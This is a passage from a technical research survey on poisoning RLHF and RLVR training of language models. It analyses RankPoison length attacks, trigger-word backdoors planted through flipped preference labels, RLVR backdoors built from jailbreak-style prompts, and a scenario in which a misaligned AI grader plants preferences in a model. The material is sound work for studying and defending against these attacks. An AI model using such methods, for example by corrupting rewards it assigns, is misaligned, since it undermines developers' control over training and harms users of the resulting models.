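If the responses with the feature are spread evenly over the top half of the scores, this comes to almost exactly $2p$ for $n=32$. Further rounds don't increase it. At $p=1\%$, for example, the feature makes up 2% of responses at every level of the top half, so 2% of the winners have it however strict the selection. The recursion's explosive growth occurs only if the feature becomes more common toward the very top of the ranking. This happens when the feature earns a fixed bonus on top of bell-shaped variation in quality, but not when the bonus stops mattering among excellent answers. A reward model's average preference for a feature is therefore a poor guide to how selection will change the feature's frequency.

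### Features that every batch contains

A policy can learn some features without exploration. Every batch contains longer and shorter answers, so a reward that rises even slightly with length can influence training from the first update. The same is true of other features that vary by degree, such as formality or flattery.

Shapira and colleagues give a formula that covers rare features and matters of degree together. Let $g(y)$ be any measurable property of a response. When the KL penalty $\beta$ is large, the optimal policy differs from the starting policy by approximately

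$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(g,r),$$

where the covariance measures how far the property and the reward rise and fall together across the starting policy's responses. For a feature that is either present or absent, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the gap in average reward, and it vanishes as $p$ goes to zero. For length, with a reward that rises by $s$ per token and does not otherwise depend on length, it is $s$ times the variance of length. No small probability enters.

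Suppose that answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 80, and that every 200 extra tokens add $\beta$ to the reward. An answer one standard deviation longer then gets $0.4\beta$ more reward, and the optimal policy's answers are about 32 tokens longer on average (exactly 32 if lengths are normally distributed). Adding the same $0.4\beta$ for a feature that starts at a frequency of one in a million would raise its frequency to about 1.5 in a million.

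GRPO divides scores by their spread within a group, so even a very shallow slope of reward against length can become a strong signal. If the answers in a group are equally good, only length separates their scores, and the size of the slope cancels out. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) derives this effect for length terms that developers add to the reward on purpose. The algebra is the same when an attacker has taught the reward model to add one.

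### RankPoison

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tested how much an attacker can lengthen a model's answers by only flipping preference labels. This is a realistic goal because providers charge by the token. They used an open dataset of 330,000 preference pairs, labeled for which response was less harmful. They fine-tuned the policy, LLaMA-7B, on 52,000 instruction-following examples and later trained it with PPO against the reward model.

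Their method, RankPoison, starts with the pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter response. It keeps the pairs whose two responses get nearly equal scores from a clean reward model, since flipping those labels should do little harm to safety training. It then flips the pairs with the largest difference in length until it has altered 5% of the dataset. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also flipped 5% at random, but only among pairs in which the longer response had lost. These random flips also favor longer responses, so they are a cruder version of the same attack and give little evidence about the effect of ordinary labeling mistakes.

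| | Clean labels | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | n/a | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Test pairs where the reward model scored the longer response higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

RankPoison made answers 36% longer, and random flips produced a little under half of that increase. Yet the poisoned reward model scored the longer response higher only about half the time, which looks like no preference for length. One reason is that the clean reward model tended to score shorter responses higher, probably because a brief refusal is usually harmless, and the attack removed that tendency.

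The test pairs also differ from the responses the policy chooses between. By the end of safety training, most of its answers to dangerous requests are refusals, and a longer refusal may well outscore a shorter one even if long answers in general do not. In one published example, both models refuse a dangerous request, the clean one in 46 tokens and the poisoned one in 127, with much repetition.

That explanation is a guess, but two other findings fit it. When Wang and colleagues trained the reward model for one epoch instead of two or three, it picked the longer response most often but led to the shortest answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a similar gap for DPO: its implicit reward is only weakly related to length on the preference data but substantially related to it on the trained policy's own responses. A developer who checks a reward model only on held-out pairs could miss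 the problem.

The attack failed with 1% of the labels altered and needed at least 3%. The policy could sample answers of different lengths at every poisoning rate, so sampling cannot explain the failure, and the obstacle must have been corrupting the reward model. More epochs of PPO made the answers even longer. The attack also lengthened answers on the larger LLaMA-13B (from 68.3 to 84.5 tokens) and on a second harmlessness dataset (from 42.3 to 55.1). It barely worked on OPT-6.7B, an older model that still gave harmful answers 41% of the time after the same safety training.

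Without the step that protects safety training, RankPoison reached an average length of 116 tokens, but harmful answers rose to 16.7%. A simple defense, deleting the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss, cut the average length to 76.8 tokens, still above the clean model's, and raised harmful answers to 12%.

Length is an easy target, so Wang and colleagues' second goal, more exclamation marks, bears more directly on rarity. They flipped 5% of the labels toward responses with more of them. The frequency of exclamation marks in the trained model's responses was 76.31%, against 1.70% for the model trained on clean labels. The 1.70% comes from a finished model, and the policy's rate before PPO may have been different. But a feature near that rate is uncommon without being hard to find, and one PPO run made it routine.

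Wang and colleagues also built a version with a prompt trigger, flipping labels only for questions beginning with "How", which make up less than a quarter of the dataset. On these questions, the poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one 70.15% of the time, and its average length rose from 65.3 to 80.8 tokens. On all other prompts, it gave a longer answer 54.37% of the time, and its average length rose from 62.3 to 71.1 tokens.

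The second result is odd because answers to prompts without the trigger grew by almost nine tokens, even though the poisoned reward model hardly differed from the clean one on those prompts. It scored the longer response higher in 44.3% of those test pairs, compared with 43.6% for the clean model. The policy may have carried the habit of writing longer answers over from the "How" questions through its shared parameters. A reward that applies only to some prompts can therefore have a wider effect than the attacker intended, which makes the attack stronger in one sense but also easier to notice.

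### The same growth without an attacker

OpenAI has described a similar but accidental spread in its own products. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), it reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and rose further with later models. The company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for that personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

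The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as everywhere else. During training, though, the creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so the case can't be used to check the recursion or the growth equation. It does show that a reward nobody designed to favor an uncommon word caused the word to spread through a commercial model over several releases before anyone understood why.

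Length also grows without an attacker, often by more than RankPoison achieved. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B models with PPO against ordinary reward models for helpfulness. Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions, 203 to 257 on technical questions and 59 to 94 in conversation. Their runs generally lasted 150 to 200 steps of 64 responses, or at most about 13,000 responses. A feature that initially appears in one in a million responses would have about a 1% chance of appearing in such a run.

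The cause was mostly in the reward models. In the preference data, the longer response won only 56% to 63% of the time, but within groups of eight responses to one prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. On the general questions, only 2% of the reward that PPO gained came from better answers of similar length. Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only closeness to a target length. Simulated judges liked the results about as much as those of standard PPO. On the general questions, they preferred the length-trained model to the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for standard PPO.

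More recent models do the same on a larger scale. Li, Lou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO against an ordinary, unpoisoned reward model, and its average answer on a set of difficult chat prompts grew steadily from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When they scaled each reward down according to the answer's length relative to its group, answers stayed at 1,178 tokens and quality scores were slightly better, so the extra thousand tokens had not measurably improved quality on the benchmark.

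So longer answers are very weak evidence of poisoning. RankPoison's 36% increase in length is smaller than the increase from clean training in two of Singhal and colleagues' three settings. Wang and colleagues could attribute the increase to their attack because they compared the poisoned model with one trained the same way on clean labels. Their choice of task also helped, because Singhal and colleagues found that a clean reward model for harmlessness scored longer answers slightly lower (a correlation of about −0.3) and that PPO against it did not lengthen them. In ordinary helpfulness training, the reward model already favors length, so an attacker's contribution would be much harder to isolate and probably less valuable to the attacker.

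RankPoison is therefore weaker support for the second view than it appears from its headline numbers. It is good evidence that altering 5% of the labels can redirect a feature that the policy already varies, but it has little bearing on behavior that the policy almost never produces.

Developers who know about the bias have had trouble removing it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compared several methods, and the best still left a correlation of 0.468 between score and length. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that correcting the reward model in advance often failed to keep the bias from returning in training, so its developers monitored answer length during the run and recalibrated the reward model whenever length grew without better results. According to the subtitle of *Reward Bias Substitution*, mitigations that target a single bias also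 "redirect optimization pressure" elsewhere.

A pass/fail reward is one way to remove the slope altogether. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a model on mathematics problems, using a second, frozen model's estimate of whether each solution was correct as the reward. Longer solutions received lower estimates even when they were equally correct, and a policy trained on the raw estimates stopped reasoning. Subtracting a correction for length did not fix the problem, because the policy could exploit any slope that remained, in either direction. Rounding the corrected estimate to 0 or 1 stopped the exploitation, because a response that had already passed could not get a higher reward.

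### Credit for near misses

Developers often return to graded rewards because complete successes can be too rare for a model to learn from under pass/fail ones. *T1* (2026), a report on training an agent to carry out long computer tasks, describes this problem. Its developers switched to rewarding the number of individual checks that each attempt passed. The same change would help an attacker, because partial credit for near misses lets training approach a rare target through more common steps.

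Suppose a target behavior consists of five independent elements, each present in 10% of the policy's responses. All five occur together in one response in 100,000. If the reward gives a bonus only for the complete set, the growth equation with $\eta\Delta=1$ predicts takeoff after around 100,000 updates. If a fifth of the bonus is given for each element separately, each element reaches half of all responses after about 66 updates, at which point about one response in 32 contains all five.

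Even the random eight-token string becomes easier to reach, since a million random attempts would contain about 80 with one correct token in the correct place.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained several models to produce an exact line from a film. The first reward was 1 for a complete match and 0 otherwise, apart from a penalty for rambling. Qwen2-7B produced the line 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% after. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.5% to only 10%, and a model that never produced the line in 10,000 samples was still at zero after training. When they switched to a reward based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the response into the target, Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact line almost 50% of the time.

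Clay and colleagues got a larger effect on a competition mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B solved it in 4% of attempts before training, in 10% after training on a pass/fail reward, and in 92% after training on a reward that gave credit for five intermediate results. Qwen2-7B learned the film line perfectly from a similar starting rate, but Qwen2.5-7B improved only slightly under the pass/fail reward, so a starting rate of a few percent does not guarantee learning under such a reward. However, the experiment covers only one problem, and the researchers could tailor the credit to its solution.

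*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) went further, testing a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a family of programming puzzles in an invented language. The model failed to solve them in 128 attempts per puzzle. Training it using GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress. Giving credit for each test passed helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Sun and colleagues then continued training the model from that point with the pass/fail reward. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to almost 100%. The growth equation predicts this pattern for a rare feature, and the partial-credit training had supplied the starting rate.

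In all of these experiments, the researchers designed accurate partial credit themselves. An attacker has to get it into a reward model through preference labels. A reward model trained only on comparisons between complete examples of the target and ordinary responses may give near misses no reward, or may reward some loosely related property that leads the policy away from the target. Edit distance had this second problem. Clay and colleagues found that a model that had already learned the film line in SFT produced an exact match less often under the graded reward than under the strict one, probably because a close approximation earned nearly as much reward.

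Partial credit can also fail to recover a behavior that earlier training has suppressed. Clay and colleagues trained one copy of the mathematics model to avoid the correct answer until its success rate was 0%. Under the graded reward, its average score rose to about 0.6 as it relearned the intermediate steps, but it never gave the correct answer.

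## When the attacker controls the training prompts

Most published backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning put the trigger in the prompt. The attacker adds it during training and again when using the finished model, so the policy never has to produce it. The policy only has to give the response the attacker wants some of the time when the trigger is present.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) shows how much harder training is when the policy has to produce the trigger itself. To expose the attack, the researchers used GRPO to train a backdoored model to name its own trigger. Early in training, the model almost never made a guess that earned a meaningful reward, and the gradient was often close to zero. The researchers got around this by replacing 10% of the sampled responses with high-scoring ones saved from earlier steps, which an attacker who writes the trigger into the prompts doesn't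 need to do.

### Coverage and response rate

As in the first section, the share of responses that earn the poisoned reward is $c \times s$. With a prompt trigger, $c$ is the share of training prompts that contain the trigger, and $s$ is how often the policy gives the response the attacker wants on those prompts. Attackers can raise $c$ directly by contributing prompts, but they can influence $s$ only through what they ask for and how they ask.

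A policy would essentially never write the string of twelve random letters from the first section. If an attacker uses that string as a trigger and gets it into 2% of the training prompts, its rarity in the policy's own outputs no longer matters. If the policy then complies with one in twenty of the harmful requests that come with the trigger, 0.1% of all responses earn the poisoned reward.

Coverage also slows the growth equation. Only triggered prompts push the policy toward the wanted response, so the push shrinks by a factor of $c$, and takeoff comes after about

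$$\frac{1}{\eta\,\Delta\,c\,s_0}$$

updates, where $s_0$ is the starting value of $s$. With $\eta\Delta=1$, the example above takes off after about 1,000 updates.

This formula suggests that the attacker needs a certain number of triggered prompts, not a certain share of the dataset. Suppose the dataset has $D$ prompts, $M$ of them contain the trigger, and the developer trains for $E$ epochs in batches of $B$ prompts. The run then has $ED/B$ updates, and $c$ is $M/D$. Their product is $EM/B$, which doesn't depend on $D$. Adding clean prompts dilutes the poison in each batch but lengthens the run by the same factor.

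Pretraining, where the model learns to continue ordinary text, seems to work this way. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had trained on more than 20 times as much data.

The cancellation assumes that clean prompts leave the wanted behavior alone. In safety training they do the opposite, because most of the prompts are harmful requests without a trigger, and the reward model pays the policy to refuse them. To see the effect, let the policy's logit for complying be $a$ on an ordinary harmful request and $a+b$ on one with the trigger. The trigger means nothing to the policy at first, so $b$ starts at zero. Let compliance lose $\Delta_-$ in reward without the trigger and gain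 $\Delta_+$ with it. Gradient ascent then moves the logit for triggered requests at the initial rate

$$\frac{d(a+b)}{dt}=\eta\,s_0(1-s_0)\,\big[\,2c\,\Delta_+-(1-c)\,\Delta_-\big].$$

The factor of 2 appears because a triggered example moves both $a$ and $b$, while a clean one moves only $a$. If the gain and the loss are the same size, compliance after the trigger rises from the start only when $c$ is above one third. At 5% coverage, the gain must be more than 9.5 times the loss. If the gain is too small, training on the clean prompts teaches the policy to refuse all requests, including triggered ones, leaving less and less compliance to reward. Training keeps pushing $b$ upward, so the backdoor can still appear later, but the run may end first.

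A real language model can probably separate a distinctive word from the rest of the prompt more easily than this two-parameter model does, so the one-third threshold is surely too high. The useful result is that the share of triggered prompts should matter when the clean prompts train the opposite behavior on similar requests, while the number of triggered prompts should matter when the clean prompts concern something else.

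### Why the policy needed ten times more poison than the reward model

Rando and Tramèr tested the first situation using Anthropic's public harmlessness data, about 42,500 conversations in which an annotator had marked the less harmful of two responses. For a random subset, they added the trigger to the end of the prompt and swapped the two labels. They trained LLaMA-2 reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and tested how often each scored the safer response higher.

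| Share of conversations poisoned | Number poisoned | Safer response scored higher, no trigger | Safer response scored higher, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | about 430 | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

These results are for the 7B model. The 13B model's accuracy with the trigger fell similarly, from 76.3% to 45.1% with 0.5% poisoning. Accuracy without the trigger didn't fall at any poisoning rate, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary prompts would see nothing wrong.

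Rando and Tramèr next trained policies of both sizes with PPO against the poisoned 7B reward models, reusing the prompts from the preference data. They generated responses to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, then removed the trigger and scored the responses with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared when they poisoned 5% of the data and was stronger at 10%. Below 5%, a single pass of PPO did not produce it in either policy. When it appeared, it worked on topics the poisoned prompts had not covered.

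Fully reversing the reward model's preference for safe answers takes about 4% to 5% poisoning, and getting that reversal into the policy takes slightly more, so the gap between the two is smaller than a comparison of 0.5% with 5% would suggest. With 0.5% poisoning, the reward model scored the more harmful response higher in 57.5% of triggered pairs, which is close to chance. The attack had removed the preference for safe answers but had not done much to reverse it. At 5%, the reversal is nearly complete. The more harmful response wins 71.8% of the time, close to the 73.3% rate at which the clean model favors the safe one.

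It is still unclear why the policy failed to learn at 3% and 4%. Rando and Tramèr mention exploration, since more poisoned data puts more triggered prompts into PPO and gives the policy more chances to produce harmful answers and be rewarded for them. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If the policy writes one response per prompt and complies with a tenth of harmful requests, one pass of PPO includes about 21 rewarded examples at 0.5% poisoning and about 210 at 5%, both small numbers. Rando and Tramèr also point out that the reward model's scores favor the harmful response by wider margins as poisoning increases, and elsewhere they suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it has to tolerate so much honest disagreement between annotators. A fourth possible explanation is that clean prompts push the policy in the opposite direction.

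Their follow-up experiments at 3% help to choose between these explanations. The attack succeeded when they ran PPO for two epochs instead of one. Both runs used the same reward model, so it must already have been corrupted enough for the policy to learn the backdoor. Label noise is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, since it would have protected the reward model first. The margins at 3% must also have been large enough, given more training. The second epoch supplied more updates and more rewarded samples, as the sampling explanation requires.

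Rando and Tramèr conclude, however, that the poisoning rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts. One epoch at 5% produced a stronger backdoor than two epochs at 3%, even though it presented fewer triggered prompts (about 2,130 versus 2,550). Wider margins or weaker opposition from clean prompts could explain this.

The single-topic attack is weak evidence for opposition from clean prompts. Rando and Tramèr poisoned only conversations about murder, again at 3%, and this time one epoch was enough. The reward model from this attack scored the safer response higher in 30.2% of triggered pairs, almost the same as in the random attack at 4%, which failed. So a more corrupted reward model does not obviously explain the success. But concentrating the trigger on one topic greatly raises its share among similar requests. If murder made up 6% of the conversations, half of the murder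 prompts would carry the trigger, which in the two-parameter model is enough for compliance to rise from the start. The backdoor worked well on murder but generalized poorly to other topics, which is expected if training on clean prompts about those topics still reinforced refusal.

Another of their experiments is less favorable to this reading. Rando and Tramèr suspected that training only for harmlessness might teach the policy to avoid answering altogether, and in some of their published samples the clean models do give the same two-word deflection to unrelated requests. Such a policy would rarely comply after the trigger. But training for helpfulness as well did not change the result at 3%. The extra data would also have reduced the share of training prompts containing the trigger, which may have offset any gain from more frequent compliance.

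These runs all changed two factors at once, because raising the poisoning rate both corrupts the reward model more and adds triggered prompts to PPO. A direct test would keep the reward model from the 10% attack and vary only the share of PPO prompts with the trigger. Rando and Tramèr released their poisoned reward models, so other researchers could run this test. Theory can't yet replace it. Yang and colleagues proved that a flipped label shifts the reward model's gradient in a predictable way, but they warn that the effect on the final policy may depend on the optimizer, the KL penalty and the kind of policy.

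### The same coverage with different response rates

Sanderson and colleagues provide a rough test of the other factor. They used the same harmlessness data, flipped the labels on 5% of the pairs whose prompts they had given a trigger, and reused the poisoned dataset for PPO, so coverage was about the same as in Rando and Tramèr's successful run. But with clean SFT data, the attack success rate after PPO was near zero.

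The most obvious difference is the starting policy. Sanderson and colleagues' SFT data included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests, and before PPO their models complied with almost no such requests unless the SFT data had also contained the trigger. Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned on ordinary conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. PPO with a clean reward model then made their policies much safer, so the policies must still have complied with many harmful requests before PPO. Rando and Tramèr also left the poisoned examples in the SFT data for simplicity, but they report that the attack works without them. Since $c$ was 5% in both studies, a much smaller $s$ in Sanderson and colleagues' models would explain the different outcomes. The models, the trigger and the way of measuring harm also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

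*BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early two-page study, is at the other extreme. It used GPT-2 as the policy and DistilBERT, a small language model, as the reward model. The policy classified film reviews as positive or negative. Shi and colleagues poisoned 10% of the reward model's data so that a trigger word in the question reversed the reward, then put the trigger into the prompts during PPO. The finished policy gave the attacker's answer in 98.37% of triggered cases. Its accuracy on clean reviews was 92.64%, against 93.76% for a policy trained without the attack.

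The policy had only two sensible answers, and the attacker wanted one of them. Even the cleanly trained policy was wrong about 6% of the time, and an untrained GPT-2 presumably much more often, so nearly every batch would have contained some wrong answers after the trigger. The attacker in this study also controls the entire training process and could have set the coverage to any level. The result therefore shows that PPO transfers the effect of a poisoned reward to the policy when both factors are large, but not how small they can be for this to happen.

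### Prompts that invite the topic

An attacker can also use prompts to make an output feature more likely. In *Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is either someone inside the company or a misaligned AI system that the company uses as a grader. The attacker wants to make a model fond of either the United Kingdom or turkeys (the birds), and wants the finished model to show this preference to everyone, without a secret word.

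They trained Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, with GRPO, using 16 responses per prompt and three graders. One grader rewarded short answers, the official purpose of the run, and another rewarded coherent writing. The third, the corrupted one, was a language model that scored each response from −1 for hostility to the target to +1 for strong praise, with 0 if the target did not come up. The range of scores matters because GRPO learns from differences in reward among responses to the same prompt. If all 16 responses to a question about British food are kind to Britain, a grader that only checked for praise would score them equally and teach the model nothing, but this one still gives the most enthusiastic responses higher scores.

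Draganov and colleagues started with 500 prompts drawn at random from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers in which 2.2% of samples mention the United Kingdom and 0.1% mention turkeys. At those rates, about 11 of the 500 would involve the United Kingdom, and there is a 61% chance that none would involve turkeys. Draganov and colleagues then replaced up to 100% of the prompts with ones that invite the topic, such as requests for stories or recipes where it would come up naturally. When a quarter of the prompts invite the topic, coverage is nearly the same for both targets, at about 25% for turkeys and 27% for the United Kingdom.

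The first test had 50 variants of a question about the model's favorite animal or country. The second had 50 questions that made the model choose between the target and an alternative. The untrained model never named the target on the first test and chose it about 20% of the time on the second. An attack counted as successful if the model named the target more than 20% of the time on the first test or chose it more than 40% of the time on the second.

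Replacing 25% of the prompts with custom-written invitations was enough to plant the preference for both targets after 120 training steps, and larger shares had stronger effects. The United Kingdom experiment with invitations taken from Alpaca itself used 50%. Alpaca has too few suitable prompts to build that version for turkeys. Planting the same preferences by SFT, on examples that don't openly mention the target, required 75%.

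Among the GRPO runs, the model became more likely to name the target as its favorite only when the target was turkeys. This result is small but has some theoretical interest, because the untrained model gave that answer to none of the 50 questions. The training rewarded praise of turkeys on prompts that made it easy, and the habit carried over to a question where the model had not shown it. An attacker who controls the training prompts can therefore sometimes instill a behavior that the model rarely produces on the prompts that matter by training it on other prompts.

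The run with no added prompts could show whether a poisoned reward can work with only the 2.2% or 0.1% that the data happened to contain, but only if that run still used the corrupted grader. Draganov and colleagues label it "Clean" but do not state whether they kept the corrupted grader. If they removed it, the run is only a baseline, and their experiment does not test the poisoned reward without the added prompts.

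They do expect coverage to matter, arguing that the grader's power to steer the model should depend on the share of prompts that let the model mention the target and earn the reward. Their tests of data filters provide some evidence on this. When the target was turkeys, a filter that compared prompts by meaning removed 68% of the added prompts and 1% of the normal ones, which cuts coverage from 25% to about 10%. The filters reduced the attack's effect more than deleting prompts at random did.

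The United Kingdom results are a reason for caution. The filters caught 6% to 11% of the custom prompts and random deletion removed 7%, so coverage stayed between 23% and 26%. At step 120 the models chose the United Kingdom in 14%, 31%, 31% and 37% of comparisons, whereas the unfiltered attack had exceeded 40%. Draganov and colleagues acknowledge that random variation between runs could explain this. If runs with nearly the same coverage can differ by 23 percentage points, the estimate that 25% coverage suffices is quite uncertain, and so is any curve of effect against coverage drawn from single runs.

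### Backdoors with an honest verifier

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their study because they saw "no injection surface" for an attacker in rule-based rewards. That claim is too broad even when the rewards really are rule-based, because an attacker could still supply some of the training prompts.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, attacked this kind of training, known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks each response against a known answer or runs the code that the policy has written. The attacker can add prompts to the training set but can't alter the program. Each added prompt combines a checkable question with a harmful request, and includes rules and worked examples under which a refusal ends the response. A policy that refuses never reaches the checkable answer and loses the reward, while one that complies and then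 answers correctly gets it. The program therefore rewards compliance without making any scoring errors.

Guo and colleagues added 200 such prompts to about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming tasks, so the added prompts made up roughly 2% of the training data on average. They trained five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO for five epochs, using eight responses per prompt. Averaged over the five models and three tasks, the attack success rate on triggered harmful requests was 69%, compared with 15% for the same models trained on clean data. The poisoned and clean models were almost equally safe without the trigger and performed almost equally well on the ordinary tasks.

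Before any training, the models already gave a harmful response to between 9% and 25% of triggered requests, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that very little coverage is enough. The trigger is a long set of instructions that already works as a weak jailbreak, a phrasing that gets a request past the model's refusals, and training made it a strong one. With 200 prompts, eight responses each and five epochs, the policy writes 8,000 responses to triggered prompts. At a rate of 14%, more than 1,100 of those would be harmful even if training changed nothing, though only the ones that also answer the checkable question correctly earn the reward.

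Guo and colleagues had also selected the prompts for this. They wrote many candidates, tested them on several Llama 3 models as stand-ins for the unknown target, and kept the ones that sometimes drew a response that was both harmful and correct. From these, they chose the 200 whose scores varied the most between attempts. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on three public sets of harmful requests.

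| | JailbreakBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, without trigger | 2.0% | 23.0% | 16.9% |
| Before training, with trigger | 18.0% | 31.0% | 21.4% |
| After the full attack, with trigger | 59.0% | 64.5% | 72.0% |
| Attack without the check for harmful and correct responses | 9.3% | 32.8% | 25.8% |
| Attack without selection for varied scores | 42.6% | 47.8% | 53.5% |

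Without the first filter, the attack made the trigger barely more effective than it was before training. The number of poisoned prompts was the same, so coverage can't explain the difference. If the policy never gives the wanted response to a prompt, that prompt adds to $c$ but not to the product.

The second filter suits GRPO, which needs groups with mixed results. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time on a prompt, only about 8% of its groups contain both outcomes, but at a 50% success rate, more than 99% do. Scores of 0 or 1 also vary most at a success rate of 50%, so by choosing prompts with highly variable scores, Guo and colleagues were in effect choosing prompts where $s$ was already in the middle of its range.

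Their results also bear on whether the number of poisoned prompts or their share of the training data matters more. With the number of poisoned prompts fixed, changing the amount of clean data made little difference to the attack. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the 200 poisoned prompts alone gave 66.5% on the mathematics task, and mixing them with 8,000 clean problems gave 67.1%. Rando and Tramèr had found that the share mattered more. The two results are compatible if the effect of clean data depends on its content, as the calculation at the start of this section suggests. Mathematics problems don't teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so they don't counteract the backdoor, whereas Rando and Tramèr's clean prompts taught refusal on every update. Neither study tested this explanation, and the difference between a learned reward model and an exact check could also matter.

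Guo and colleagues found that, with 50 to 200 poisoned examples, RLHF was harder to backdoor than SFT or RLVR. They attribute this to the weak signal that a lightly poisoned reward model gives the policy. A verifier avoids this problem because it gives the full reward for every correct answer from the first update. In this respect, an uncorrupted verifier can be more useful than a corrupted reward model to an attacker who can write the prompts.

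The attack's trigger is long and conspicuous, so a developer who read the training prompts would have a fair chance of noticing it. Guo and colleagues say the method is so far limited to jailbreaks. The attack does refute the general claim that verifiable rewards give attackers no way to poison training. Sanderson and colleagues are still right on the narrower point that an attacker can't poison preference labels that don't exist.

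An attacker can also supply the responses. In decentralized GRPO, several participants generate responses on their own computers, and *Hail to the Thief* (2025) examines attacks by participants who submit poisoned ones. Sampling doesn't protect the developer against these attacks, because the attacker's text enters the batch directly. Sanderson and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the developer trusts whoever runs the computation.

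In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for reinforcement learning outside language models. They planted backdoors in agents by tampering only with the training simulator, without changing or even observing the rewards. They prove that the attack succeeds under general conditions, and some of the backdoors carried over to real robots. Like an added prompt, a simulator determines which situations the agent meets, and this can be enough to determine what the agent learns from an untampered reward.

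### Fresh prompts from a trusted source

A developer can defend against many of these attacks by not reusing the prompts from the preference data. If the reinforcement learning prompts are new and come from people the attacker can't influence, none will contain the secret word, so coverage is zero and the backdoor never earns a reward. Rando and Tramèr did not report a run with fresh prompts, so the failure of their attack there is a prediction, but a safe one because it doesn't depend on how well the policy explores. Their reward models also behaved normally on prompts without the trigger, so the corruption should have little effect on training with fresh prompts.

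The attacker could instead choose a trigger that will turn up in other people's prompts. Rando and Tramèr found that a single common symbol or a row of question marks corrupted the reward model about as well as an invented word. But if such a symbol appears in one prompt in a thousand, 5% of prompts are harmful requests, and the developer uses 31,000 fresh prompts, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, only one or two prompts would contain both the symbol and a harmful request, which is far too few. A fixed string common enough to give useful coverage on fresh prompts would also be triggered by ordinary users, and the developer would be more likely to find it.

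Broader triggers ease this conflict somewhat. *GREAT* (2025) studies RLHF backdoors triggered by a family of natural phrasings, based on emotional tone, and aims for them to work on phrasings absent from the training data. Fresh prompts from real users will include some in the right tone. Any large set of prompts will also include plenty of questions beginning with "How", the trigger in one variant of RankPoison. In both cases the attacker gives up some control over who sets off the backdoor.

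Fresh prompts protect even less against attacks with no trigger, such as a reward bonus for length or for naming a company. Changing the prompts may raise or lower the coverage of the rewarded feature, but the developer would have to know which feature to avoid. A developer with trusted prompts may also still have a poisoned SFT dataset.

It is harder to ensure that the source of the prompts is trusted. Customers are a common source of realistic prompts, and any of them could be an attacker. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), the attacker is an ordinary user of a chat service who can only send prompts and vote on responses. The attacker writes a prompt that raises the rate of the wanted text, so that the model produces it some of the time, and then votes for it. The developer later trains on user feedback, and that training reinforces the text, with the vote as the reward.

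Companies that sell reinforcement learning as a service give customers even more control. In the setup *Bait* (2026) examines, the customer supplies the training environment, including the instructions and the function that scores responses, while the provider controls sampling and updates. A malicious customer can make the environment issue harmful instructions with any chosen probability and score compliance highly, and so controls prompt coverage directly. The remaining natural obstacle is the policy's tendency to refuse, which lowers the response rate.

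Filtering untrusted prompts is a poor substitute for knowing where they came from. The meaning-based filter that caught 68% of Draganov and colleagues' turkey prompts caught only 6% of their custom United Kingdom prompts. They also tested a filter that looks for unusually frequent words. Set to flag 10% of clean data, it flagged 77.6% of a legitimate set of harmful requests used to teach refusals. A developer can't discard most of the safety data to remove a few poisoned prompts.

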